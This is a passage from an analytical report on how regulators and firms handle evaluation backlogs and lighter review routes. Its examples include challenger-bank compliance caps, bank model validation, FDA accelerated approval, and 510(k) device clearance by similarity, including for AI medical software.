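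Businesses have an incentive to let growth outpace their checks, because new customers bring in revenue immediately, while a late review may cost nothing for years. Monzo earned about £4.5 million from the accounts affected by its breaches and control failures. The FCA's usual formula produced a penalty of only about £800,000 for that part of the case, before a discount for settling. The regulator added £10 million, partly because it was concerned that firms might otherwise decide growth was worth the risk of a breach.

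### What enforcement orders leave out

Regulators write these orders about firms that failed, so the orders can show how a backlog develops, but not how often fast growth leads to one. Suppose a country has 100 fast-growing financial firms and the regulator penalizes five for backlogs. The five orders could be identical whether only those five firms had backlogs or sixty did.

The law firm HSF Kramer (2025) reports that 75 of the FCA's 130 open enforcement cases concerned financial crime. That count reflects the regulator's priorities as well as firms' conduct, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. Other failures may never come to light, and the FCA considered breaches of restrictions like Monzo's unlikely to be detected unless firms had strong checks of their own.

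A regulator's review of a whole group of firms is better evidence, because it can include firms that nobody has accused of wrongdoing. In 2021 the FCA reviewed six challenger banks, which are new competitors to the established high-street banks. According to the FCA's *Financial crime controls at challenger banks*, the six made up more than half of the relevant firms and had over 8 million customers. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA review finds weaknesses in some challenger banks financial crime controls* (2022) reports that the FCA found alerts closed for inconsistent or inadequate reasons, and controls that had not kept up with changes in the business.

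This suggests that the problem extends beyond a few notorious firms. But six banks are a small sample, and Monzo was one of them. The FCA also chose fairly new banks that offered quick sign-up, where such problems seem most likely.

### Limiting growth until the checks catch up

Good examples of firms that slow down in time are hard to find, because such firms have no reason to appear in an enforcement order. Monzo is a small example. In June 2020 it stopped accepting politically exposed persons, people such as senior officials who may carry a higher risk of corruption, because it could not check them properly. The decision was only partly voluntary, since the regulator had raised concerns about Monzo's controls that same month.

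In 2021 Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, limited the online bank N26 to 50,000 new customers a month. N26 had been adding about 170,000 a month, according to Banking Dive. BaFin's *N26 Bank GmbH* (2021) attributes shortcomings in the bank's risk management to its growth, and says the limit would free resources for customer checks, monitoring and reporting. BaFin also appointed a special commissioner to monitor the bank's progress in fixing the shortcomings, and said it might relax the limit as the work progressed.

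A cap like this slows the growth of the workload but doesn't reduce it, because existing customers continue to generate alerts. N26 had about 3.7 million revenue-generating customers in 2021. If no customers leave and alerts rise in proportion to customers, adding 170,000 customers a month would increase alerts by about 55% in a year, while adding 50,000 a month would increase them by about 16%. At the lower rate, the bank would still need more investigators but would have a better chance of hiring and training them in time.

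The cap did not produce quick results. BaFin later fined N26 €9.2 million for persistently filing late reports in 2022, when the cap was already in force, though some of those reports may have concerned older transactions. Sifted's *N26 growth limits lifted by German financial regulator* (2024) reports that the restriction stalled the bank's growth and led it to spend over €100 million on compliance in two years. BaFin lifted the cap in June 2024. Finextra's *Lifting of BaFin restrictions boosts growth at N26* reports that the bank was soon signing up more than 200,000 customers a month.

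In December 2025 BaFin imposed new restrictions and appointed another monitor. Bloomberg Law's *N26 Hit With BaFin Monitor in Fresh Setback for Digital Lender* (2025) reports serious deficiencies, particularly in risk and complaint management. These are different from late reports of suspicious activity, so they do not show that the old backlog had returned. N26's experience is weak evidence about caps in general, since the bank was also spending heavily and working under a commissioner, and there is no similar bank without a cap to compare it with.

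Still, N26's cap had two advantages over Monzo's restriction. A regulator can enforce a limit on all new customers by counting them, without relying on the bank to judge who is risky. BaFin also tied any easing of the cap to progress, so N26 could not return to its old pace of growth until it had made improvements. But such a cap also turns away ordinary customers, who are usually most of the applicants.

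## Release before the evaluation is complete

Nobody at Coinbase decided that 100,000 alerts could safely wait. The queue grew because analysts could not keep up. An organization can also decide openly to let people use a product before anyone has finished evaluating it. This is a provisional release, and a complete one has four parts:

- a statement of what evidence is missing
- compensating controls, which are restrictions or extra monitoring that stand in for the missing evidence
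- a date by which the evidence is due
- someone with the power to withdraw the product if the evidence is bad or never arrives

Suppose a bank limits a new customer's balance to £500 until staff verify the customer's address, and closes the account if they cannot do so within 30 days. This is a provisional release. If the bank instead opens an ordinary account and busy staff check the address four months later, it has a backlog. The address is unverified in both cases, but in the first someone has considered the risk and limited it. If the 30 days pass and nobody closes the account, the first case becomes a backlog too, although the £500 limit still applies.

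### Bank models used before validation

American regulators expect independent reviewers to validate a bank's models. Under the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, these reviewers should generally not use the model or have a stake in whether it passes. Developers can do some of the testing, but an independent reviewer has to examine that testing critically and make further checks.

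The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, adopted this text in 2017 from guidance that two other regulators had issued in 2011. All three replaced it with SR 26-2 in April 2026, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

Both versions let a bank use a model before validating it, but for different reasons. The 2011 text covered cases where scarce data "or other limitations" kept the bank from doing the necessary work beforehand. The bank was supposed to document this, tell users and senior managers, and offset the uncertainty with controls. SR 26-2 gives the example of "an urgent business need". In such a case, the Federal Reserve expects the bank to pay more attention to the model's limitations, explain them to the people affected, and choose controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

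This change matters because an outsider can check whether data is lacking, whereas urgency is largely a judgment by the managers who want the model. Under the 2011 text, if validation revealed significant deficiencies, the bank was also to stop using the model or constrain it tightly until they were fixed. The new section on validation has no such rule and says only that validation clarifies "whether corrective actions may be warranted". Neither version sets a deadline for finishing a late validation.

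SR 26-2 is also not enforceable in itself. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They therefore have little power to stop a bank from using an unvalidated model until the problem is serious. The guidance covers the first two parts of a provisional release but sets no due date. It also does not recommend that banks publish their exceptions, so it is hard for outsiders to learn how these turn out.

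A well-chosen control can still prevent a lot of harm, even when nobody knows how wrong a model is. Suppose a bank lends with an unvalidated model but caps the total at $10 million. The model predicts that 3% of the money will be lost, but the true figure is 12%. The bank loses $1.2 million instead of $300,000, which it can survive. With monitoring alone, the bank would discover the error only after borrowers began to default, and by then it might have lent much more.

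### Accelerated approval of drugs

Drug regulation provides much better evidence on results. In 1992, in response to the AIDS crisis, the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs for serious conditions that have few other treatments. A company normally has to show that its drug helps patients feel better, function better or live longer. For accelerated approval, it can instead show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measure expected to predict such a benefit. Many cancer drugs qualify because they shrink tumors.

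*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) explains that a good surrogate has to do more than correlate with health. Patients with smaller tumors may live longer on average, but a drug that shrinks tumors may still not lengthen life if the tumors soon grow back or the drug itself is toxic. Some surrogates have strong evidence behind them, such as lower LDL cholesterol, which the FDA accepts as a sign of lower heart risk even for regular approval. For accelerated approval, a surrogate only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit.

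The company then has to run a confirmatory trial to test whether the expected benefit is real. If it is, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If not, the agency can withdraw the approval.

Accelerated approval therefore has all four parts of a provisional release, but its compensating controls are fairly weak. The label describes the uncertainty and restricts which patients should take the drug, but it does not limit how many patients take it. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that patients in a confirmatory trial have a safety board that reviews interim results and can recommend stopping the trial. People who take the same drug outside the trial do not have this protection.

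In June 2020 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Zepzelca, a drug for small cell lung cancer, because it shrank tumors. Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, reports that the confirmatory trial of 724 people found no gain in survival. Median survival was 8.7 months with Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months with older chemotherapy. The FDA withdrew the approval for this use on September 30, 2026, more than six years after granting it. Zepzelca caused fewer severe side effects (35% of patients against 64%), so some patients may still have been better off with it.

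### Aducanumab

The most controversial accelerated approval was for aducanumab (Aduhelm), Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. The drug clears amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain. Biogen had already run trials that measured patients' symptoms, and the FDA's outside advisers voted that the results did not justify regular approval. In June 2021 the agency instead gave the drug accelerated approval, using plaque reduction as the surrogate endpoint, and three of the advisers resigned.

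Accelerated approval is meant for cases where evidence of clinical benefit is not yet available. In this case some was available, and it was unconvincing. If a regulator can switch to a surrogate whenever the clinical results disappoint, a failed evaluation becomes a reason for provisional release. A defender could reply that unclear trials leave a real question open, and that a further trial could settle it. But people interviewed by Kaltenboeck and colleagues named the use of accelerated approval as a "salvage option" among the signs that a drug would do badly later.

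Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for the drug despite the missing evidence. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, imposed the strongest control by agreeing to pay for this class of drugs only under conditions tied to gathering more evidence. That started another dispute, because Medicare was demanding clinical data that the FDA had not required.

Biogen later discontinued the drug and terminated the confirmatory trial, and the approval ended in November 2024, according to IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026*. The trial ended without establishing whether the drug helped patients.

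### The argument for releasing early

The argument for provisional release has three premises: that waiting for full evidence causes deaths or loses money, that the missing evidence will arrive, and that someone will withdraw the product if it proves bad.

A simple model shows how these fit together. Let q be the chance that a drug works. Suppose the same number of patients start it each month, and that each gains b if it works and loses h if it does not, through side effects or by missing a better treatment. Let S be the number of months that a working drug spends under provisional approval, and F the number that a failed drug does. Early release then does more good than harm on average if

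q × b × S > (1 − q) × h × F.

The first premise is that b is large. The other two premises keep F small. If the evidence comes late or nobody acts on it, F grows, and releasing early can become a bad decision.

### What patients gain by not waiting

The gain is large for some drugs. Accelerated approval gave patients early access to antiretroviral drugs for HIV and to imatinib, which improved outcomes for people with one type of leukemia. Merck credits accelerated approval with bringing Keytruda, now a widely used cancer drug, to patients about three years sooner.

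In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated the overall effect on Medicare patients of 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 through 2020. They combined survival results from trials with data on how many people took each drug. They estimated that about 179,000 patients got early access and gained about 76,000 years of life in total, or roughly five months each on average.

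The gain was very unevenly distributed. Three approvals accounted for 68% of it, while 41 of the 90 uses produced none and four appeared to shorten lives. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, about $263,000 per year of life gained. These estimates come from a model that counts a drug as adding nothing if no survival data exist, so it may miss some benefits. The model also counts survival differences that could be due to chance.

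Someone with advanced cancer may not live to see the result of a three-year trial, so asking them to wait for certainty amounts to refusing them the drug. Many such patients would accept a gamble that a healthy person would not, and it is hard to see why a regulator should overrule them if they understand the odds. But Naci and colleagues note that many patients strongly want to know that a drug will help them live longer.

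Letting patients decide also does not produce the missing evidence. In *What happens if post-approval studies are delayed or do not show benefit*, the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch argues that it "shirks an important obligation for FDA", which is to make companies show that their drugs work. In NPR's *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track* (2023), Gregg Gonsalves, who campaigned in the 1980s for faster access to AIDS drugs, still describes early access as a bargain, but says companies have broken it by not confirming the benefit.

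### Whether the missing evidence arrives

*Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) examined 177 confirmatory trials required for drugs approved between January 2012 and July 2021. Companies had a median of 3.5 years to finish. By September 2021, 100 of the trials were complete or due, and 54 of those were late. Half of the late trials had finished, typically a year after the deadline, and 24 were still incomplete, a median of 1.8 years overdue. 46% of cancer trials were late, compared with 15 of the 16 trials in other fields.

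The 54% figure probably makes the companies look more punctual than they were, because a trial due in 2023 counts as on time if it finished in 2020 but is left out if it was heading for a long delay.

A rough comparison of two studies that used different methods suggests that long delays have become less common. In *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano found 24 overdue requirements in January 2026, with a median delay of about 4.6 months. Seven were more than a year late. Deshmukh and colleagues also counted 24 late, incomplete trials as of September 2021, but those were much further behind, and the count left out drugs approved before 2012.

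A trial can also finish without supplying the missing evidence. Liu and colleagues followed 46 uses of cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 for more than five years. The ASCO Post's *Fewer than half of accelerated approval drugs demonstrated benefit within 5 years* reports that 43% showed longer survival or better quality of life. Another 41% did not, and 15% had no results yet, according to Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024).

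AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) adds that 22% of the 46 left the market and 15% still had trials under way. The FDA converted the other 29 to regular approval, although only 20 of the 46 had shown either benefit, so it converted at least nine without such evidence. In a larger group of 48 conversions, 29 again relied on surrogate measures.

Regulators can have defensible reasons for granting a cancer drug regular approval without evidence that it lengthens life. For example, patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which makes a real survival benefit harder to detect. Still, a patient who reads that a drug now has regular approval could easily think that trials have shown it lengthens life.

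Similar delays affect safety studies that the FDA requires after regular approval. The agency approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021 on condition that the manufacturer run a safety study of 300 patients. By the fall of 2025 the study had enrolled 21, according to Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*. The study was supposed to measure liver damage, among other harms, and the FDA meanwhile identified dozens of cases of it with a possible or probable link to the drug. Hilzenrath found hundreds of required studies behind schedule.

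A company that already sells a drug has little financial reason to hurry a confirmatory trial, which costs money and may end those sales. Recruitment is also harder, because patients who can get the drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it.

### Starting the trial before approval

In December 2022, Congress tried to fix this by changing when the trial begins. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be "underway prior to approval", or within a set time afterwards, and can specify its design, enrollment targets and completion date, according to FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025). Companies must report progress every 180 days instead of once a year. The law also gave the agency a faster way to withdraw drugs.

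Under 2025 FDA guidance, a trial generally counts as underway if it has begun enrolling patients, has a realistic completion date and is making progress toward it. If the FDA decides that a drug needs such a trial, it does not intend to approve the drug until the company has started the trial.

There was already good evidence that starting the confirmatory trial early helps. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers 102 cancer uses that the FDA converted from accelerated to regular approval. Conversion took a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years if it was not. The FDA's cancer data give averages of 3 and 4.9 years, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*.

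Some of that difference may come from the drugs, since companies probably start trials sooner when they expect them to succeed. Some of it comes from the head start, because a trial that began a year before approval has a year less to run afterwards. That head start is the purpose of the rule, which moves part of the wait to before the drug is on sale.

The FDA does not have to use these powers, as a researcher stressed in NPR's *The FDA recently gained more leverage over pharmaceutical companies* (2023). In one 2024 case, the agency refused accelerated approval because the confirmatory part of a trial had not begun enrolling, according to Premier Research's *Accelerated approval and confirmatory trials*. In September 2025 it made an exception for Forzinity, a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. The small company behind the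 drug had planned to pay for the confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval, so a strict rule might have prevented both the approval and the trial. Experts at a National Academies meeting wanted confirmatory trials to start early by default and the FDA to explain each exception publicly, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*.

It is too early to credit the reform with the shorter delays found in January 2026. Many of the trials due by then were for drugs approved before the law passed, and the FDA began pressing companies about failed cancer drugs in 2021.

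### Whether failed drugs leave the market

The FDA now withdraws cancer approvals much more often. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since. In most cases the company agreed to withdraw after the FDA asked. Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite an analysis in which the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. If those periods refer to when the FDA approved the drugs, part of the fall is due to shorter follow-up, since a drug approved in 2018 can't yet have been on the market for ten years before withdrawal.

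Tibau and colleagues found that 30 of 166 cancer drug uses approved between 1992 and 2022 were later withdrawn. The median time on the market before withdrawal was 3.8 years, and a quarter of the withdrawn uses stayed on the market for about eight years or more.

Companies have formally contested withdrawal only three times. The process took 11 months for Avastin in breast cancer and 30 months for Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. It took seven months for the cancer drug Pepaxto, under the faster procedure.

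The record is less reassuring outside cancer. In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease in which the body lacks a protein called dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought the drug should raise dystrophin to at least 10% of the normal level, but in trials levels reached less than 1%. The manufacturer, Sarepta, missed the deadline for confirming a benefit and still sells the drug.

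Sarepta's gene therapy for the same disease, Elevidys, missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial. The FDA gave it regular approval anyway for patients who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. After several patients died of acute liver failure, the agency demanded that Sarepta stop all shipments. Parents protested, and the FDA allowed treatment to resume for patients who could walk. Early access leaves people depending on a product or hoping to get it, and their objections make withdrawing it harder than refusing it at the start would have been.

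Delay also increases the number of people who receive a failed drug. In the Medicare study, about 30,000 patients (17%) took cancer drugs for uses that the FDA later withdrew. Among those who gained early access in 2020, the share was 26%.

The study's breast cancer figures give a sense of how much this matters. Of six uses, three lengthened survival, and these spent an average of 16.3 months under provisional approval. The other three spent 36.4 months. With q = 1/2, S = 16.3 and F = 36.4, the inequality becomes

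b > 2.2 × h.

A working drug would have to help each patient more than twice as much as a failed drug harms each patient. Many cancer drugs might do that, and six uses are too few to generalize from. But if the failed drugs had been withdrawn as quickly as the successful ones gained regular approval, the benefit would have had to be only slightly larger than the harm.

Part of the problem is that a drug with accelerated approval stays on sale unless the FDA acts to end the approval. If the approval expired on the due date unless the company had delivered its evidence, the company would have a reason to hurry. But patients would sometimes lose a useful drug because a trial ran late, which is a real danger for a disease like Barth syndrome, where a company may struggle to find enough patients. That excuse is much weaker for common cancers, where an expiry date with a short extension for good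 reasons seems worth the risk.

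## Risk tiers, fast tracks and claims of similarity

A provisional release postpones the full evaluation, but an organization can also decide that some products never need one. A risk tier is a class of products or changes that receives a set depth of evaluation, so that evaluators spend most of their time where a mistake would do the most harm. A fast track is an official route with a shorter or lighter evaluation for cases that meet set criteria. A similarity claim is the argument that a new version needs little testing because it is close to one already tested, so the evidence gathered on the earlier version also applies to it.

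A risk tier, a fast track and a claim of similarity can all apply to one product. US law puts infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the body, in the middle risk tier for medical devices. A manufacturer can use that tier's lighter route to market by claiming that its new pump is similar to one already on sale.

### How banks rank their models

Under SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, a bank decides how closely to examine a model based on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio involved. Purpose is what the model is used for, and models used to meet regulatory requirements or manage the bank's financial risks are generally more material.

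A bank that judges a model immaterial may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. A model that predicts late payments belongs in a low tier if staff use it to choose who gets a reminder letter, but the same model belongs in the top tier if they use it to set reserves against $5 billion of mortgages.

Materiality is how serious a mistake would be. The guidance covers the likelihood of a mistake separately, as inherent risk, which rises with a model's complexity, the number of assumptions behind it and the weakness of its data. Banks are also supposed to assess their models together. If 40 small models all take house prices from the same faulty source, a bank that ranks them one at a time will give all 40 light scrutiny. The 2011 guidance had already called materiality an "important consideration", according to the law firm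 Sullivan & Cromwell, but the new text puts much more weight on it.

Risk tiers don't seem to have freed up as much time as they should. *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, part of a Risk.net series comparing how banks manage their models, reports complaints that scarce staff are validating models of limited importance. The series, which draws on a study of 44 banks, also found that many have no documented plan for the failure of a top-tier model. The complaints come from people who would benefit from lighter rules, so they are weak evidence that the reviews are excessive. But managers do have a reason to be overcautious, because they may be blamed if a model they ranked low fails and won't be blamed for an unnecessary validation.

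SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but it still covers other kinds of AI. A bank's own governance practices are supposed to determine the controls for the excluded systems.

Excluding generative AI from the framework can be reasonably defended. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, suggests that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework, but that banks still need to govern it. Even a critical American Banker piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that applying the old framework rigidly to language models was slowing sensible uses. It objects that regulators removed the framework without replacing it, just as banks begin to link AI agents in chains where one agent's error becomes the next one's input. The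 regulators plan to ask the industry for information on both generative AI and AI agents, according to the consulting firm CRA (2026).

The defense holds for test methods but not for risk tiers. A bank can check a credit model by comparing its predictions with later defaults, but it has no equally simple check for an AI agent that handles customer complaints. It can still say what the agent is for and how much money depends on it, so regulators could have kept such systems in the ranking and left the test methods open. Instead, the guidance leaves them out because they are new, which would normally be a reason to examine them more closely. The gap is limited, since the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers.

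### Priority review and the voucher program

The FDA selects drugs for priority review, which has a six-month deadline, by their expected benefit. The company has to meet the same evidence requirements as in a standard review, so the main difference is how soon reviewers get to the work.

Moving one application forward pushes others back unless the agency also adds staff. Suppose a team has six applications that each take a month. If it reviews the last one first, it decides on that drug five months sooner and on each of the other five a month later, so the total wait is unchanged. The reordering is worthwhile if patients need the sixth drug more than the others, but only extra reviewers, like those the 1992 fees paid for, can shorten the wait for everyone.

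In June 2025 the FDA announced a faster track, the *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, with a target of one to two months for reviewing drugs that have a voucher, compared with six months or more under its other priority programs. Companies submit parts of an application as they finish them, and reviewers discuss their recommendations with senior officials in a panel modeled on hospital meetings where specialists discuss a cancer case. The legal standard for approval stays the same. The FDA approved the lung cancer drug Hernexeos 44 days after its application was filed, which the agency dates to January 13, 2026.

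McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, reports that by November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs that received them, several at least eight months sooner than usual. It had awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May. Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the program, but the health department denies this.

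To qualify, a drug must serve at least one of five national priorities. Some, such as meeting a large unmet medical need, resemble the test for priority review. Others, such as affordability and moving production to the United States, may be good policy but don't make a drug quicker to evaluate. They also leave much room for discretion. McGovern describes scrutiny of whether companies that met President Trump's demands, for example on prices, got preferential treatment. The signatories of a letter published by the consumer group CSPI (2026) objected to both politicized selection and the short timeline. RAPS's *DIA*, from a society of regulatory professionals, reports that Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's new-drugs office, called that timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers".

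It is too early to say whether the fast decisions were good. The first voucher approval came in December 2025, and safety problems often take years to emerge.

Priority review and vouchers do not officially reduce the evidence required, so if they cause harm, it will probably be because reviewers are rushed, as with the deadlines. More staff could help with that. Other fast tracks do reduce the evidence required, and more reviewers would not make up for the missing trials.

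### Clearing a device by comparison

The main American example is medical devices, which a 1976 law sorts into three classes. Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, carry little risk, and most can go on sale without formal testing. Class III devices, such as implantable pacemakers, carry the most risk and need premarket approval. To get it, the manufacturer has to show, normally with a clinical trial, that the device is reasonably safe and effective.

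Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, typically reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate, often with laboratory tests and no trial on patients. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reports that an average of 2,825 devices a year were cleared this way between 2008 and 2017, while 31 received premarket approval.

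Running a trial for a wheelchair with a new armrest would be wasteful. The 510(k) route also lets manufacturers make a long series of small improvements without years of delay between them. But equivalence only supports the conclusion that the new device adds no hazards and works at least as well as the old one, as *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* points out, so the new device may be dangerous if the old one was.

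The FDA cleared the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's predicates, their predicates and so on, through 95 devices and more than five decades, back to three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), all three had been discontinued long before because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips.

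The implant's surface, metal joint and head size each resembled a feature of an earlier device, although the head was larger. But no earlier device had combined all three. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". Evidence on each feature separately provides little information about how they behave together.

In England and Wales, about 13% of patients with the implant needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements in general. A trial that followed 200 patients for five years would see about 26 repeat operations instead of the usual six or so. Ardaugh and colleagues note that the problem was visible in Australia's national registry after nine months. The manufacturer, DePuy, recalled the implant worldwide in 2010.

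Metal-on-metal hips were in Class III, so the risk tier was not the problem. Congress had temporarily let some older types of Class III device use the 510(k) route until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or required full approval. In 1990, Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for completing those decisions. In December 2012, 19 types were still using the 510(k) route.

### How small differences add up

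*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015. They had a median of 33 ancestors each, spread over about seven generations, and one had 165.

If each version goes a fraction d beyond the one before it, version n goes beyond the tested original by

(1 + d)ⁿ − 1.

Over ten versions, steps of 5% compound to a total change of 1.05¹⁰ − 1, or 63%. Each comparison is still truthful, because each new version is within 5% of the last.

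The result depends on what each version is compared with. A rolling reference is the most recent version, whether or not anyone tested it fully. A fixed reference is the last version that had a full evaluation. Suppose a company has to run a full evaluation whenever a version is more than 20% beyond its reference:

| Version | Beyond the previous version | Beyond the original | Beyond the last version fully tested, with a fixed reference |
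|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 5% | 22% | 22%, so test |
| 6 | 5% | 34% | 10% |
| 8 | 5% | 48% | 22%, so test |
| 10 | 5% | 63% | 10% |

With a rolling reference, the 20% limit never triggers an evaluation, however many versions the company releases. If the reference is fixed, the company evaluates two of ten versions, and nobody uses an untested version more than 16% beyond a tested one.

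The 63% figure holds only if every change is in the same direction, as when each new hip has a larger head than the last. If the ten changes are unrelated, they combine like perpendicular distances, and the total is about 5% × √10, or 16%. Real products also rarely differ along a single scale measurable in percent, so someone has to choose the measure, and a company under pressure will be tempted to choose one on which its product has barely changed. Even a small change can do great harm if it crosses a threshold.

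A fixed reference also has to be a good product. Comparing the ASR XL directly with the hip implants of the 1970s would have removed the chain, but surgeons had given up on those implants.

### What recalls can show

Critics and defenders of the 510(k) route have argued for years over recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects a device or takes it off the market. Recall classes are numbered in the opposite order from device classes, so a Class I recall is the most serious kind even though Class I devices are the lowest-risk.

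An early study by Zuckerman and colleagues, *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (2011), examined the FDA's high-risk recalls from 2005 through 2009. A later review, *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, reports that 80 of the 113 recalls involved devices cleared through 510(k). Many devices use that route, however, and Ralph Hall, who had run a similar study, objected that recall counts mean little without device counts. By his figures, reported in Deshchenko's *Legislators put FDA in the hot seat over device approval process* (2011), fewer than 0.5% of 510(k) submissions led to a Class I recall. FDAnews' *Analysis Counters 510(k) vs. PMA Recall Comparison* gives a similar figure, 80 out of 16,522.

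Dubin and colleagues accounted for both the number of devices and the time each spent on the market. Contrary to the usual claim, they found that about 32% of devices with premarket approval had a recall within nine years, compared with 13% of devices with 510(k) clearance. The rate of Class I recalls was 7.3 times as high for devices with premarket approval as for those with 510(k) clearance.

This doesn't mean that clinical trials make devices worse, because devices with premarket approval are the riskiest to begin with, and the FDA often watches them more closely after they go on sale. For the same reason, the study can't show whether a trial would have made any particular 510(k) device safer. Recalls are also a poor measure of what testing could have caught. The Institute of Medicine's *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data* (2011) attributes 28.8% of 510(k) recalls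 to manufacturing errors, which a trial of the design would often miss. And FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) lists the failed hip's recall as Class II, the middle category, so a study of Class I recalls alone would leave it out.

Comparisons among 510(k) devices are more informative about similarity claims. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) found that devices whose predicates had a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have one themselves (95% interval 3.6 to 11.4). The law allows recalled devices as predicates unless the FDA or a court has ordered them off the market.

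*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* covers 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 through 2018, of which 11.4% had a Class I or II recall. The chance of recall was about 9 percentage points higher for devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls, although fewer than 1% of devices did so. It was lower for devices whose newest predicate was older, but by less than one percentage point for a typical difference in age. This small effect fits the case against a rolling reference, since faults in an older predicate have had more time to emerge.

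Eric Henry, an adviser at a law firm that works with manufacturers, was not alarmed. In an interview with Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*, he argued that companies fix the faults behind recalls, that many recalls are minor corrections, and that a later change to a predicate may have caused its recall without affecting the device that copied it. The point about minor corrections doesn't apply to the 6.4 figure, which covers only Class I recalls. His other two points might explain part of the figure, as might the fact that some kinds of device fail more often whoever makes them. But these explanations are unlikely to account for all of a sixfold difference, and a regulator could act on it with little effort by demanding more evidence whenever a predicate has a serious recall.

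### Agreeing on changes in advance

A significant change to a 510(k) device requires a new submission. That is awkward for AI medical software, because its developers may want to retrain it every few months as they collect more data. In 2022 Congress explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the tests each one must pass, and the risks involved. The manufacturer can then release updates covered by the plan without a new submission.

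For example, a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans might have a plan that allows retraining on scans from more hospitals, as long as each new version detects at least 90% of the strokes in a set of 2,000 scans that the developers never train on. Extending the program to children would fall outside the plan and require a new application.

Such a plan avoids the problem with a rolling reference because its pass mark is fixed. If version 1 detects 94% of strokes and each update loses one point, every update might pass a comparison with the previous version, but the plan would stop the sixth version, which detects only 89%. The plan also moves the regulator's work to the start, so later updates add little to its queue.

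But repeated testing makes a pass less reliable. If a bad update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 bad updates passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Reusing the same scans makes this worse, since developers gradually learn what passes. The scans also become less representative as hospitals buy new scanners. And a plan can cover only the changes its writers anticipated.

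All the devices in the recall studies above came to market before the 2022 law, so those studies can't show how well such plans work. A plan also carries forward the evidence for the first version, which may be limited. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that the AI devices cleared through 510(k) in 2024 relied mainly on 141 predicates, of which 50 contained no AI. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that recalls of AI devices were uncommon, but that they came soon after clearance and mostly involved products without clinical validation. It suggests, among other remedies, that clearances lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data.

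### Whether a cheap sign predicts the risk

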